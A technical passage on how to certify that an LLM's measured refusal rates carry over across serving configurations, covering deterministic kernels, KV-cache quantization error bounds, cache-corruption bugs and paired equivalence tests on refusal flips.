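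Qi and colleagues also found an exception to Thinking Machines' claim that a model's forward pass gives the same bits each time it repeats the same work. On an H100 GPU with the default attention software, a prompt run alone in its batch with greedy decoding produced different answers across runs. At token 280, one score had changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which switched the order of the top two tokens. Disabling that software made the runs identical. An issuer should therefore run the reference setting repeatedly before comparing it with other settings.

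### What a fixed order costs

In 2025, Thinking Machines generated 1,000 short answers from an 8-billion-parameter model in 26 seconds with ordinary kernels and 42 seconds with its faster batch-invariant version. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to about 34% on a model of the same size and recommended its batch-invariant mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

Measurements from 2026 of how much deterministic modes slow a model vary widely. Rane measured a slowdown of about 4% on a 4-billion-parameter model, though on a GPU shared with other jobs. Xin and colleagues tested models of 30 and 70 billion parameters on four GPUs and found that each output token took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long as normal in SGLang's deterministic mode and 2.83 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM's. Large models spread over several GPUs probably slow down more because the deterministic modes also restrict how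 the GPUs combine their results. Detent reduced the ratio to between 1.04 and 1.17.

Guaranteeing identical answers can also slow service for users who don't need them. *LLM-42* reports an experiment in which the throughput of the whole batch fell by 56% when one request that required determinism was added to ten that didn't.

The speed of the special kernels matters to a certificate because outputs stay identical only while those kernels are running. If an operator uses them for the safety evaluation but switches them off in production to save money, the argument no longer covers the production servers. Most operators would presumably switch them off if latency rose tenfold, but some might keep them if the slowdown were 4% or even 17%.

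### Exact features compared with an ordinary rerun

Rane tested these arguments on a working server, using nine configurations that each differed from the reference in one feature. Seven changed an exact feature, meaning one that would leave the output unchanged if arithmetic were exact: prefix caching, chunked prefill, a lower limit on concurrent requests, switching off CUDA graphs (recorded sequences of GPU operations that the software replays to save time), and three forms of speculative decoding. The other two changed the precision, one with an FP8 KV cache and the other with FP8 weights.

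The model was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, running in vLLM at temperature zero on one consumer GPU. For each configuration, it answered 3,380 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and Rane graded the answers as right or wrong. A flip here is a question whose grade differs between two runs.

Default kernels can change answers even when nobody changes a setting, so Rane ran the reference configuration five times. For three runs, Rane restarted the server and kept the questions in the same order. The changed answers, or flips, among these runs give a restart floor. For the other two, Rane shuffled the questions so that different ones shared a batch. Flips between the shuffled and unshuffled runs give a scheduling floor. Rane then repeated the whole experiment with batch-invariant kernels.

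| Comparison | Flips with default kernels | Flips with batch-invariant kernels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reference restarted | 1.38% | 0% |
| Reference with questions reordered | 1.72% | 0% |
| Seven exact features | 1.47–1.78% | 0% |
| FP8 KV cache | 3.36% | 3.91% |
| FP8 weights | 3.38% | 3.43% |

With default kernels, the exact features changed about as many grades as reordering the questions did. For one word problem, the reference gave the correct answer, 26, in all three restarts. With prefix caching on, the text matched the reference for the first 46% of its length, then gained an extra word, and the calculation ended at 13. Other answers changed from wrong to right, so accuracy barely changed.

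The choice of floor affects the conclusion. Three of the seven exact features flipped significantly more grades than restarting did, which met the condition Rane had set in advance for saying that exact features flip answers. But both reordered runs also flipped significantly more grades than restarting did, even though no feature had changed. None of the seven features flipped significantly more grades than the scheduling floor, which is the fairer comparison for a busy server because its requests never arrive in the same order twice.

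With batch-invariant kernels, the seven features reproduced the reference text word for word on all 3,380 questions. The changes under default kernels must therefore have come from batch-dependent rounding. The FP8 changes remained because storing a number in eight bits changes its value, and fixing the order of addition cannot restore it.

Compared with one default-kernel reference run, the FP8 cache changed 63 answers from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong, so a check on accuracy alone would have passed it. A certificate that limits an average rate might still cover such a cache, but the issuer would have to measure the cache's effect on that rate. These grades don't show whether FP8 caches change refusal.

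### A gate that rejected an unchanged server

Rane turned the comparison into a gate, an automatic check that decides whether a change may go into service. The gate fails a change if the flip rate exceeds the floor by clearly more than half a percentage point, passes it if the excess is clearly smaller, and is otherwise inconclusive. A separate test requires accuracy to stay within one point.

To check the gate, Rane treated each of the three restarts of the reference as a new configuration and compared it with the other two. All three should have passed because nothing had changed, but the second failed. Holding out one restart leaves only one pair from which to estimate the floor. The first and third restarts happened to differ on just 25 questions (0.74%), while the first and second differed on 62 (1.83%). With the second restart held out, the floor was estimated from the first and third,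 so it was too low and ordinary variation exceeded it.

Rane therefore recommends using either at least three reference runs, including reordered ones, or batch-invariant kernels, which reduce the floor to zero. With three restarts as the reference, the gate still gave no verdict on five of the seven exact features or on either reordered run. With batch-invariant kernels, it passed every unchanged run and every exact feature, and failed both FP8 configurations.

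### How far the result carries

The study covers one small model, one version of vLLM and one GPU. None of its questions tests refusal, and it used greedy decoding throughout.

The flip rates under default kernels are unlikely to carry over to refusal. Long mathematical answers flipped most, at 4.53% to 6.53% for the exact features on the hardest set, because each extra token is another chance to diverge. The rate was at most 0.41% on multiple-choice general-knowledge questions. Refusal usually shows early in an answer, so its flip rate may be closer to the multiple-choice rate, although Kadadekar's batching experiments did find flips in refusal. The FP8 cache flipped 2.63% of the general-knowledge grades, which suggests that short answers protect less against a change in precision.

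The finding of zero differences under batch-invariant kernels carries over more easily to prompts on other topics. The order in which a kernel adds numbers may depend on the prompt's length and how the software divides it up, but it should not depend on whether the prompt concerns algebra or explosives. The certificate also rests mostly on this design, because the sample alone provides weaker evidence. With 95% confidence, 3,380 matching texts show only that fewer than 0.09% of such prompts would differ, or 900 in a million.

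### Faults that break exactness in practice

Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, tested the KV cache, which nearly every server uses and which should not affect the output. They ran three models on 700 mathematics problems with the cache on and off, in 16-bit precision (FP16). All 31,500 pairs of answers differed somewhere, even with greedy decoding. In a smaller test with 32-bit numbers, no tokens changed. The model computes keys and values one token at a time as it writes when the cache is on, but recomputes them all together when it is off, and the two methods can round differently in 16 bits.

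The 32-bit test is good evidence that rounding matters, but the size of the effect is doubtful. The average divergence between the two sets of token probabilities is more than 10 in one of their tables and about 0.11 in another, and the difference is not clearly explained. Their claim that 32-bit arithmetic cut the divergence by eight orders of magnitude uses the larger figure, but the matched figures give a reduction of between six and seven orders. A rate of 100% is also surprising, because only 25% to 29% of texts changed in Rane's reference reruns, which used a coarser 16-bit format. Something besides rounding may have contributed.

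Chodavarapu and Xu conclude that 32-bit arithmetic is the only current fix. Rane's results suggest otherwise, at least for prefix caching, which batch-invariant kernels made exact in 16-bit arithmetic. A certifier can still learn from Chodavarapu and Xu that a certificate has to cover the program that runs a method, because "mathematically equivalent" describes only the method.

Serving software also contains bugs. It divides the KV cache into blocks and keeps a table of which blocks belong to which request. Cheong and colleagues collected 29 past bugs in vLLM and SGLang in which a request read or wrote the wrong block, or read one that held no valid data, and their checker found eight more. In one of these bugs, two requests shared the cached opening "It is", and the second request wrote its next word, "job", over the "is". Every later request that reused the opening read the corrupted version.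 If the shared text had been a system prompt with safety instructions, the same bug could have damaged those instructions for many users without crashing the server.

Most of these bugs appear only when several features run together. One required both chunked prefill and CUDA graphs. When Cheong and colleagues reproduced it, requests wrote into other requests' blocks 276 times per run, and 30 of 64 outputs differed from those of the corrected software. A study that changes one feature at a time from a plain configuration could miss such a bug.

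Comparing outputs can miss faults too. Most of the past bugs caused no visible symptom when Cheong and colleagues replayed them, but a later change to a kernel could turn a harmless fault into a harmful one. Their checker, KVGuard, tests whether each request has permission to use the block it touches. For a 14-billion-parameter model, KVGuard adds 3.0% to the time per token on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang. It can more than triple that time for a very small model, so the team intends it mainly for testing before release. KVGuard does not check the scaling factors that low-precision formats use, so an operator with an 8-bit cache needs another way to test those.

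### Which combinations identity can cover

If each feature preserves the output whatever the other settings are, then any combination of these features also preserves it, and the features cannot interact. In Chimeraforge's 72 combinations, batch size, prefix caching and speculative decoding account for a factor of 12. With batch-invariant kernels and the exact acceptance rule, these three should not change the output distribution. That would leave six cases to measure, from two cache precisions and three temperatures.

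For the deployment with an 8-bit cache, 32 requests per batch and a temperature of 0.7, evaluators could drop the batch size from the list of changes to test if it doesn't affect the output. They would still need to test the cache and the temperature, along with any interaction between them.

Rane's experiment supports only part of this reduction, because it tested the exact features with a 16-bit cache. Suppose a program processes a new prompt using fresh 16-bit keys but reads reused keys from an 8-bit cache. Prefix caching would then change the numbers that reach the model, so it would no longer be an exact feature. According to Rane, *Same Request, Different Answer* found that differences caused by prefix caching grew with quantization. The issuer therefore needs to check the exact features again at each cache precision.

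The claim also depends on hardware. *Batch Invariance*, the documentation for vLLM's deterministic mode, describes the mode as still in beta, lists the models its developers have validated, and notes an exception for some models spread across several GPUs. Ordinary batch invariance does not guarantee the same output on two GPUs as on four, though *CoRun* (2026) describes kernels that fix the order of addition across different numbers of GPUs. Claims of support need testing, because Yang, In and Zhang (2025) found in a student report, *Batch-invariance*, that the outputs of every small model they tried varied with the batch under the first version of vLLM's mode.

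To check a setting, the issuer can first run the reference setting several times with the requests in different orders and confirm that the text never changes. The issuer can then run the full combination planned for deployment, at low and high load, on prompts that include long inputs, shared openings and borderline requests. If even one word changes, the setting is not exact and has to be measured instead.

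The issuer must also confirm that each feature was active, since a feature that never switched on would pass trivially. Rane checked the server's counters and found that 1.4 million tokens had been reused from the prefix cache. Above temperature zero, fixed seeds allow the same word-for-word comparison for batching and caching. This comparison does not work for speculative sampling, which uses its random numbers differently and can give a different answer from the same distribution. For that feature, the issuer has to inspect the acceptance rule and check that it uses the same probabilities the software samples from.

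## Settings with a bounded numerical error

An 8-bit cache can change the output even with batch-invariant kernels, but an issuer might avoid a new safety test by proving that the change is too small to matter. The cache can affect an answer only through the logits $z_i$, the model's next-token scores. If it barely changes the logits, it should barely change how often the model refuses.

### A limit on every logit

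Suppose the new setting moves every logit by at most $e$. At temperature 1, the numerator of a token's probability, $\exp(z_i)$, can change by a factor of at most $\exp(e)$, and so can the denominator, $\sum_j \exp(z_j)$. In the worst case they move in opposite directions, which changes the token's log-probability by $2e$. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for an answer of $n$ tokens

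$$\exp(-2en) \le \frac{P_c(y \mid x)}{P_r(y \mid x)} \le \exp(2en)$$

The unsafe rate adds up the probabilities of unsafe answers, so it cannot grow by more than the same factor:

$$R(c) \le \exp(2en)\, R(r)$$

| Largest change in any logit | Factor for 20 tokens | Factor for 500 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.0001 | 1.004 | 1.105 |
| 0.001 | 1.04 | 2.72 |
| 0.01 | 1.49 | about 22,000 |

Over 500 tokens, a limit of 0.0001 would be excellent, because an unsafe rate of 1% could rise only to 1.105% and a rate of one in a million would barely change. A limit of 0.01 gives no protection over the same length, because it allows a 22,000-fold increase, which puts the upper bound for a 1% rate far above 100%.

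With a limit $L$ of 2% and a reference bound $U$ of 0.57%, the rate may grow by a factor of at most about 3.5, so $e$ can be at most 0.00125 for 500-token answers. Ordinary 16-bit arithmetic can exceed that maximum, since BF16 represents numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, which is 100 times as large. When Qi and colleagues reran an unchanged setting, one logit moved by a full step. With $e$ at 0.125, the factor for 500 tokens exceeds $10^{54}$, so the direct bound could not certify even that rerun.

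The figures for 20 tokens apply only if the score depends entirely on the first 20 tokens of the answer. That might be true of a rule that checks whether an answer opens with a refusal, but not of a judge that rates how useful the whole answer is to an attacker. Either way, the limit on the logits has to hold for every prompt and every partial answer the model could write, including those that lead to unsafe endings.

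### Temperature zero and the margin test

At any temperature $T$ above zero, the exponent becomes $2en/T$. At a temperature of 0.7, a logit change of 0.01 over 500 tokens gives a factor of 1.6 million, compared with 22,000 at a temperature of 1. At temperature zero there is no finite factor, because reversing a near-tie between the top two tokens changes the probability of the originally top-ranked token from 1 to 0.

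A margin test can still give a guarantee. Suppose the top token's logit leads the next one by $m$. The new setting can lower the leader by at most $e$ and raise its rival by at most $e$, so the leader stays on top if

$$m > 2e$$

If this holds for every token of the reference answer, the two settings choose the same first token, then read the same context and choose the same second token, and so on to the end. The issuer therefore needs to record margins only along the reference answers. A prompt that fails the test may still produce the same answer. If 4% of the test prompts fail, the unsafe rate across all the test prompts can change by at most four percentage points.

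The test is strict. In the near-tie between "know" and "have" that Yuan and colleagues reported, "know" led by 0.125 in the logits in the first configuration, so only a proven error limit below 0.0625 would have guaranteed the same choice. The test also works for sampling with fixed seeds if the issuer measures the lead after the software adds its random noise and requires the lead to exceed $2e/T$.

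### A limit on the average change

The direct bound assumes the worst error at every token, but the average error may be far smaller. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the next token has probabilities $p_i$ at the reference setting and $q_i$ at the new one, the divergence in units called nats is $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$.

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the divergence between whole answers is also a sum. This is the chain rule, in which $D_t$ is the divergence at token $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it:

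$$D(P_r \,\|\, P_c) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim P_r}\left[D_t(y_{<t})\right]$$

Pinsker's inequality then limits how much the probability of any outcome can differ between the two settings. Applied to unsafe answers, it gives

$$|R(c) - R(r)| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D(P_r \,\|\, P_c)}$$

An average of 0.00001 nats per token adds up to 0.005 nats over 500 tokens. The square root of half that total is 0.05, so no unsafe rate can change by more than five percentage points. To limit the change to three points, the average would have to be at most 0.0000036 nats per token.

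Pinsker's inequality gives a loose bound when the reference rate is low. Scoring answers as safe or unsafe cannot increase the divergence, so the divergence between the two distributions of safe and unsafe labels is also at most 0.005. If the reference rate is 1%, this limits the new rate to about 2.3%, a rise of 1.3 percentage points, whereas Pinsker's inequality allows a rise of five.

Because the chain rule takes an expectation over the reference model's answers, the issuer must measure the per-token divergence on answers that the reference model generates at the certified temperature from prompts in the certificate's population. An average over encyclopedia text does not qualify. The measurement must continue to the end of each answer. At each token, the new setting must use a history that it has quantized from the start, because a fresh 16-bit history would leave out accumulated error.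 Rare contexts can dominate the average. If one context in 10,000 has a divergence of 1 nat, those contexts alone contribute ten times the allowance of 0.00001, and a test on a few thousand tokens would probably miss them.

The divergence between two settings is estimated from samples, so it needs its own margin for sampling error. Like a check for identical text, it covers every property of the answers, not only refusals. It can't be used at temperature zero, because it becomes infinite whenever the top token changes.

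Published figures are far above the allowance. *WitCert* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured a divergence of 0.0042 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with an 8-bit cache that kept its most extreme key channels in 16 bits. The test covered 32 tokens of the model's own output. If the figure is a per-token average, as it appears to be, it is about 400 times what a five-point limit over 500 tokens allows. Even over 20 tokens, it would allow a change of up to 20 points.

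### Bounds computed while the model runs

Three 2026 papers describe servers that compute error bounds during generation and return to higher precision when a bound is too large. Their bounds start at attention, the step in which the model reads its cache. An attention head compares the current token's query with every stored key, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and averages the stored values using those weights. Quantizing the keys shifts the weights, while quantizing the values changes the numbers being averaged.

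*Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (Calver, 2026) bounds the error in each attention head's output at each token. The system keeps 8-bit keys and 4-bit values on the GPU and the 16-bit originals in ordinary memory. When it stores a block of 16 tokens, it records the largest rounding error among the block's values. A head's output is an average of the values, with weights that sum to one, so the error from rounding the values cannot exceed the weighted average of these recorded errors.

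For keys, the software uses each channel's rounding step to find the largest possible change $\Delta$ in any attention score. By the argument used above for logits, the share of attention that can move between tokens, which is the total variation between the attention weights before and after rounding, is at most $\tanh \Delta$. At Calver's typical $\Delta$ of 0.18, this limit is about 18%. To reduce it, the system aims to read 16-bit keys for the blocks that hold 99.5% of the attention and 8-bit keys for the rest.

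Wei and colleagues bound the total variation in two ways and count how often the bound stays below 0.2, a threshold at which up to a fifth of a head's attention can still move. One method stores a short summary of each key's rounding error. Its bound is valid for any query but loose. It was below 0.2 in 20.7% of checks for an 8-bit integer cache and 1.9% for an FP8 cache without scaling.

The other method adds controlled random noise before rounding, which allows a tighter bound with a 1% chance of failure per request. It cleared 54–81% of steps in models of six to seven billion parameters, but only 26–30% in a 72-billion-parameter model. Its proof assumes that the queries do not depend on the rounding noise, but in ordinary generation they do, because each new token depends on earlier attention outputs. Wei and colleagues tested 1,000 freely generated requests and found no violations, which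 they describe as validation rather than proof.

### Falling back to higher precision

When a check fails, Calver's system first reads more 16-bit keys and values. If necessary, it then recomputes a single head, and finally a whole layer. In tests with 64,000 tokens of context, it recomputed 1–2% of heads and never a whole layer. Each token took 2.7 to 4.8 times as long as with an ordinary 16-bit cache, depending on context length.

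Wei and colleagues copy back the cache blocks that contribute most to the excess, and in the median case one block out of 128 was enough. Before any fallback, their server produced 75–82% as many tokens per second as a 16-bit server in the main test, and 43% under many short simultaneous requests, but it held 1.88 times as many tokens in the same memory. With fallback on, the server also moved a median of 2.8 GiB per request back to the GPU.

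Someone judging such a certificate should check the bound on the output the server returned, as well as the bound that triggered the fallback. At 64,000 tokens, Calver's largest bound on the error from keys was 13.6 before fallback, although most were below 0.4. Calver infers that fallback removed the extreme cases. But the system recomputes a head when the ranking of its blocks looks unreliable, regardless of the bound's size, and the software did not log the bounds on the outputs it returned.

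Both the proof and the fallback code can be wrong. An early formula by Wei and colleagues passed 32,256 checks because the checks compared averages. In a two-token example, the formula gave a limit of 0.006 when the true shift was 0.050. In their first full test of fallback, the model scored 2 out of 100 instead of about 79 because the backup copy contained only zeros. An earlier test had passed because it checked only that the server did not crash and that data moved.

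### From attention to the next token

A head's output passes through the rest of its layer and every later layer before it reaches a logit. Wei and Liu (2026), in *Pricing the Risk of Runtime Compression*, try to relate the error in a head's output to the error in the logits. Multiplying the worst-case amplification of all 43 layers of a large DeepSeek model gave $10^{221}$, which is too large for a useful bound. A proportional estimate also failed, because the change in the model's final internal state stayed almost the same when they raised the energy of an injected disturbance 16-fold. A more accurate cache may therefore not reduce the output error in proportion.

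Their theorem instead concerns the total variation between next-token distributions, added up over the answer. Under its conditions, this running total stays within a budget $B$ except with a small probability $f$. That is the right kind of quantity for a safety certificate. Imagine running both settings side by side with shared random numbers, so that they choose the same token as often as possible. At each step they part with a probability equal to the total variation, so the two answers differ with probability at most $B + f$, and

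$$|R(c) - R(r)| \le B + f$$

A budget of two percentage points and a 1% failure probability would meet a margin of three percentage points for any scoring rule. Over 500 tokens, that budget allows an average shift of 0.00004 per token.

The running system does not yet provide such a budget. It adds up errors in the stored keys and values, and the server stores new entries in exact form when the total would otherwise exceed its limit. An older scheme, which divided the permitted risk among events in advance, stored 30% of entries in exact form in a held-out test. The new method reduced this to 14%, and its checks added about 3.8% to running time. But Wei and Liu have no proven conversion from these cache errors to next-token probabilities. Even limiting the shift in one attention read to 5% would require a threshold of 0.0332, while the deployed threshold is 35.34, about 1,064 times looser.

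A typical case is not enough. In direct measurements on one prompt, the next-token distribution shifted by an average of 0.000016 over 160 random roundings, well within the allowance. But the upper confidence limit from the same sample was 0.055, and a shift that large would use up a two-point budget on the first token. Across 80 texts, the average shift ranged from 0.000002 to 0.26. These figures are for the single token that follows a text, not a generated answer.

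### When a bound could replace a refusal test

Calver shows that small attention errors can change answers. On RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tasks, accuracy at 8,000 tokens fell from 90.8% to 83.9%, although the computed bound on value error never exceeded 0.05. In a smaller run, restoring 16-bit values cut the drop to 0.4 points. Calver attributes the drop to errors that accumulate across layers and tokens.

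In a separate retrieval test, 39 of 100 trials passed with the 16-bit cache and 39 with the certified cache, but 16 trials passed only with the 16-bit cache and another 16 only with the certified one. Some of these 32 mismatches may come from rounding differences between the two attention kernels, not from quantization.

Large attention errors can also be harmless. Wei and colleagues tested a 2-bit cache that moved more than a fifth of the attention in 21.9% of steps, yet the model retrieved the hidden fact in 23 of 24 prompts. In their most striking repair, fallback restored a retrieval and question-answering score to 79.7 after the unscaled FP8 cache had reduced it from 79.3 to 22.8. This repair came without a guarantee because the server triggered fallback at a threshold of 5, and total variation cannot exceed 1, so the bound served only to rank risks.

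None of these tasks measures refusal. A cache that passes every retrieval test might still cause the model to comply with a borderline request it would otherwise refuse, and a cache that loses a fact in a long document might not change a firm refusal.

A runtime certificate could replace the comparison of refusals only if it kept the total next-token shift over the whole answer below the margin, in every context that the quantized model reaches on the certified prompts. Fallback would also have to remove earlier errors. Recomputing a head gives the exact output for its inputs, but those inputs already carry errors from earlier layers and tokens. When the total shift approached its limit, a server could instead rebuild the entire cache at 16 bits from the text so far and continue at full precision. Later tokens would then add only ordinary rounding differences.

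For the deployment with an 8-bit cache and a temperature of 0.7, current bounds are more useful for choosing test prompts than for setting the limit on how far refusal may move, which still has to come from comparing the answers. An issuer could log the prompts on which the cache distorts attention most and include them in the matched-pair test.

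## Comparing one setting with the reference

When a new setting changes the output and no proof limits the change tightly enough, the issuer has to run the model at both settings and count how often its behaviour differs. The runs are compared in matched pairs, with the same system prompt and token limit. The judge sees the answers in shuffled order without knowing which setting produced them. The issuer also reruns the reference setting to measure the noise floor, which is how often behaviour differs when the setting stays the same.

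The issuer needs far fewer prompts if it pairs them, testing both settings on the same set, because chance differences between two separate sets would add noise to the comparison. Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful prompts and 2% of prompts flip between settings. With separate sets, each set would need about nine times as many prompts as the paired test to be equally precise.

The results go into a two-by-two table. Kadadekar (2026), in *Technical Report 149*, compared 16-bit and 8-bit caches in three small models at temperature zero. His published rates and flip counts imply this table for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 204 harmless XSTest prompts:

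| | 8-bit cache: answered | 8-bit cache: refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| 16-bit cache: answered | 42 | 7 |
| 16-bit cache: refused | 4 | 151 |

For these harmless prompts, a refusal counts as a failure. With the 8-bit cache, the model refused $b = 7$ prompts that it answered in the reference setting and answered $c = 4$ that it refused there, so over-refusal rose by $(b-c)/n = 3/204$, or 1.5 percentage points. A table for harmful prompts works the same way, with $b$ counting answers that changed from safe to unsafe.

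### McNemar's test

McNemar's test asks whether the flips lean in one direction more than chance would explain. If the new setting made no difference on average, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of at least seven out of eleven flips going towards refusal would be

$$\sum_{k=7}^{11} \binom{11}{k} \frac{1}{2^{11}} = \frac{562}{2048} = 0.27$$

The two-sided version also counts equally lopsided results in the opposite direction, which doubles the p-value to 0.55. Both p-values are far above the usual threshold of 0.05. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses the one-sided version to check whether an optimized model does worse than the original, since only a decline matters there.

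A p-value above the 5% threshold does not show that the settings are equivalent. Suppose five of 100 prompts flip, all from safe to unsafe. The unsafe rate has risen by five percentage points, but the two-sided p-value is 0.0625, which is not significant. With fewer than six flips, the two-sided test cannot reach the 5% threshold. An issuer who treated "not significant" as a pass could therefore guarantee a pass by testing very few prompts.

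*Technical Report 145*, an earlier study of the 8-bit cache, used McNemar's test and found no significant change in refusal for any of three models. But the Qwen model's measured safety rate differed by 3.1 points between caches, and only 9 of the study's 22 equivalence tests passed at a three-point margin.

### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the settings differ by at least the margin and requires the data to rule that out. In the procedure known as two one-sided tests (TOST), the issuer tests two hypotheses about the true change $d$, where $m$ is the margin:

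$$d \ge m \qquad \text{and} \qquad d \le -m$$

If the data reject both at the 5% level, the change lies within the margin. With enough flips, the issuer can do this using a confidence interval. The estimated change and its standard error are

$$\hat d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The test passes if the whole interval $\hat d \pm 1.645\,SE$ falls between $-m$ and $m$. This is a 90% interval because each of the two tests leaves 5% in one tail.

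For the 204 harmless prompts, the interval runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 4.1. It includes zero and extends beyond the three-point margin, so there are too few prompts to establish either a significant difference or equivalence.

Kadadekar nevertheless reports that this model passes on XSTest. He combined the harmless prompts with 199 harmful ones, all of which the model refused with both caches. Adding the harmful prompts cut the estimated difference from 1.5 points to 0.7 and narrowed the interval, whose upper end he puts at 2.5 points. The calculation is valid for that mixture, but it does not show that over-refusal stays within three points on harmless requests.

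His report also states that 11 of its 12 comparisons would pass at a one-point margin, but five of the intervals extend beyond one point, so only seven would pass. Anyone judging a certificate can check this in a minute if the issuer publishes the intervals.

A non-inferiority test drops the second hypothesis and checks only whether the new setting could be worse by the margin or more. The new setting passes if $\hat d + 1.645\,SE$ is below $m$. This test suits a limit on unsafe answers, with over-refusal tested separately using its own prompts and margin. The Qwen model's result on the harmless prompts would fail this test too, because the upper end of the interval is 4.1 points.

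### How many prompts one comparison needs

The number of prompts depends on the margin $m$ and the flip rate $f$, the share of prompts whose outcome differs between settings. If there is no true difference, TOST needs approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 f}{m^2} = \frac{8.56 f}{m^2}$$

The 1.645 sets the error rate at 5%, meaning the chance of passing a setting whose true change is as large as the margin. The 1.282 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of passing a setting that makes no difference. A non-inferiority test has only one way to fail, so 0.842 replaces 1.282. With a flip rate of 2%, the formulas give these numbers:

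| Margin | Prompts for TOST | Prompts for non-inferiority |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 points | 190 | 140 |
| 1 point | 1,700 | 1,200 |
| 0.5 points | 6,900 | 4,900 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts required, while doubling the flip rate doubles it. The formula doesn't include the overall refusal rate or the number of prompts with unchanged outcomes.

These numbers are minimums. If the new setting actually raises the unsafe rate by half a point, a non-inferiority test with a one-point margin needs about 4,900 prompts instead of 1,200, because only half a point separates the true change from the margin. The approximation is also poor when flips are few. With 190 prompts and a three-point margin, the test passes with two flips to unsafe and none to safe. A setting that turned 3% of prompts unsafe would produce two or fewer such flips about 7% of the time, so the true error rate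 can exceed the stated 5% unless the calculation is exact.

A paired study can also detect smaller changes than its author estimates. Kadadekar estimates that the smallest changes his comparisons could detect were 14 to 28 points, and he warns that they could miss changes between 3 and 14 points. His estimates equal 280 points divided by the square root of the number of prompts, which would be right if every prompt flipped. At the 2.7% flip rate he found for Qwen on XSTest, the same calculation gives a smallest detectable change of about 2.3 points for 403 prompts, instead of 14.

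### When the model refuses everything

All three models in that study refused every JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT prompt with either cache. Kadadekar calculated his intervals by bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the observed pairs to see how much the result varies. Since no pair had flipped, every sample gave a change of zero, and the interval ran from zero to zero, as it would have with only ten prompts.

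The rule of three gives a more honest limit. If each prompt has a probability $p$ of flipping to unsafe, setting the chance of no such flips in $n$ independent prompts, $(1-p)^n$, equal to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of n prompts flips, the true flip rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This limit is 3% for the 100 JailbreakBench prompts, almost exactly Kadadekar's margin, and about 1% for the 313 StrongREJECT prompts. Reducing it to 0.1% would take 3,000 prompts without a flip.

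The limit applies only to prompts like those in the test, and if the model refuses every test prompt, the results show little about how close it came to complying. Suppose a new setting lowers the refusal token's lead over the compliance token by one unit on every prompt. At temperature zero, the model still refuses a prompt where the lead was five units, but complies with one where it was half a unit. A test containing only prompts with five-unit leads would find no flips, even though the new setting weakened every refusal.

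Most of Kadadekar's harmful prompts seem to have drawn firm refusals. His 3,537 matched pairs contain 27 flips, of which 15 are on harmless XSTest prompts and 11 are on HarmBench requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The remaining flip is the only one among the 2,731 pairs that involve other harmful requests. The study therefore provides good evidence about firm refusals, but its evidence about borderline ones comes mainly from copyright requests and tests of over-refusal.

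Running the same prompts again is no substitute for testing more prompts. Suppose 2% of the prompts in a population would flip. A sample of 100 prompts has a 13% chance of containing none of them, and running each prompt ten times at temperature zero leaves that chance almost unchanged. If no prompt flipped, an issuer who counted the runs as 1,000 independent observations would claim an upper limit of 0.3% on the flip rate, when the data support only 3%. A study makes the same mistake if it tests one set of prompts at several batch sizes and adds up the results, because a single unstable prompt may flip at every size. The issuer should count prompts, or resample whole prompts with all their runs when calculating an interval.

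### Borderline prompts and repeated samples

Harder prompts make a test more sensitive because more of them are near the boundary between refusing and complying. *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026), an internal report behind Kadadekar's batching paper, reran part of an earlier experiment on 187 prompts that had scored near the middle or had flipped before. The share of safety labels that changed with batch size rose from 0.51% to 1.68%. The higher rate is a poor guide to ordinary traffic because the researchers chose the prompts partly for having flipped. An issuer can avoid some of that bias by choosing borderline prompts using only runs of the reference setting.

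Borderline prompts also need to be reported separately. If they make up 5% of the population and their unsafe rate rises by ten points, and the rate for other prompts rises by 0.2 points, the overall rise is $0.05 \times 10 + 0.95 \times 0.2 = 0.69$ points. An unweighted average over a test set that was half borderline would give 5.1 points.

Repeated sampling is one way to find such prompts. *The Instability of Safety* collected 20 answers to each of 876 harmful prompts from four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the label varied across seeds on 5.1% of prompts at temperature zero and on 23.6% at temperature 1. Unstable prompts, meaning those for which fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared a label, were concentrated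 in copyright. They made up 89% of the 112 prompts about copyright and none of the 15 about self-harm. A test set chosen for instability could therefore end up testing mainly how models handle copyright.

Above temperature zero, two answers to the same prompt can differ by chance. The issuer can therefore draw several answers to each prompt at each setting, find the share that are unsafe, and subtract one setting's share from the other's. The average of these differences across prompts estimates the change in the unsafe rate, and their spread gives the standard error.

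Suppose every prompt has a 10% chance of an unsafe answer at both settings. With one answer per prompt at each setting, chance alone makes one answer safe and the other unsafe for 18% of prompts, and TOST requires about 1,700 prompts for a three-point margin. With ten answers per prompt at each setting, it requires about 170. The total is about 3,400 answers in both cases, so repetition reduces the number of prompts needed but not the computing time. It also doesn't broaden a narrow set of prompts.

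*The Instability of Safety* recommends one answer per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones, based on how often a small sample gives the same majority label as all five seeds. For the Llama model, a single answer matched the five-seed majority on 98.7% of prompts at temperature zero, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1. These percentages are slightly too high because the five answers include the one being checked. The majority label is also the wrong target for a certificate that limits an unsafe rate, because a prompt with two harmful answers out of five counts as safe despite an unsafe rate of 40%.

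In the same study, full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, possibly because the answers were less coherent. More variation therefore does not necessarily mean more harm, and an issuer comparing temperatures should report the net change in unsafe answers alongside the number of flips.

### The batching study

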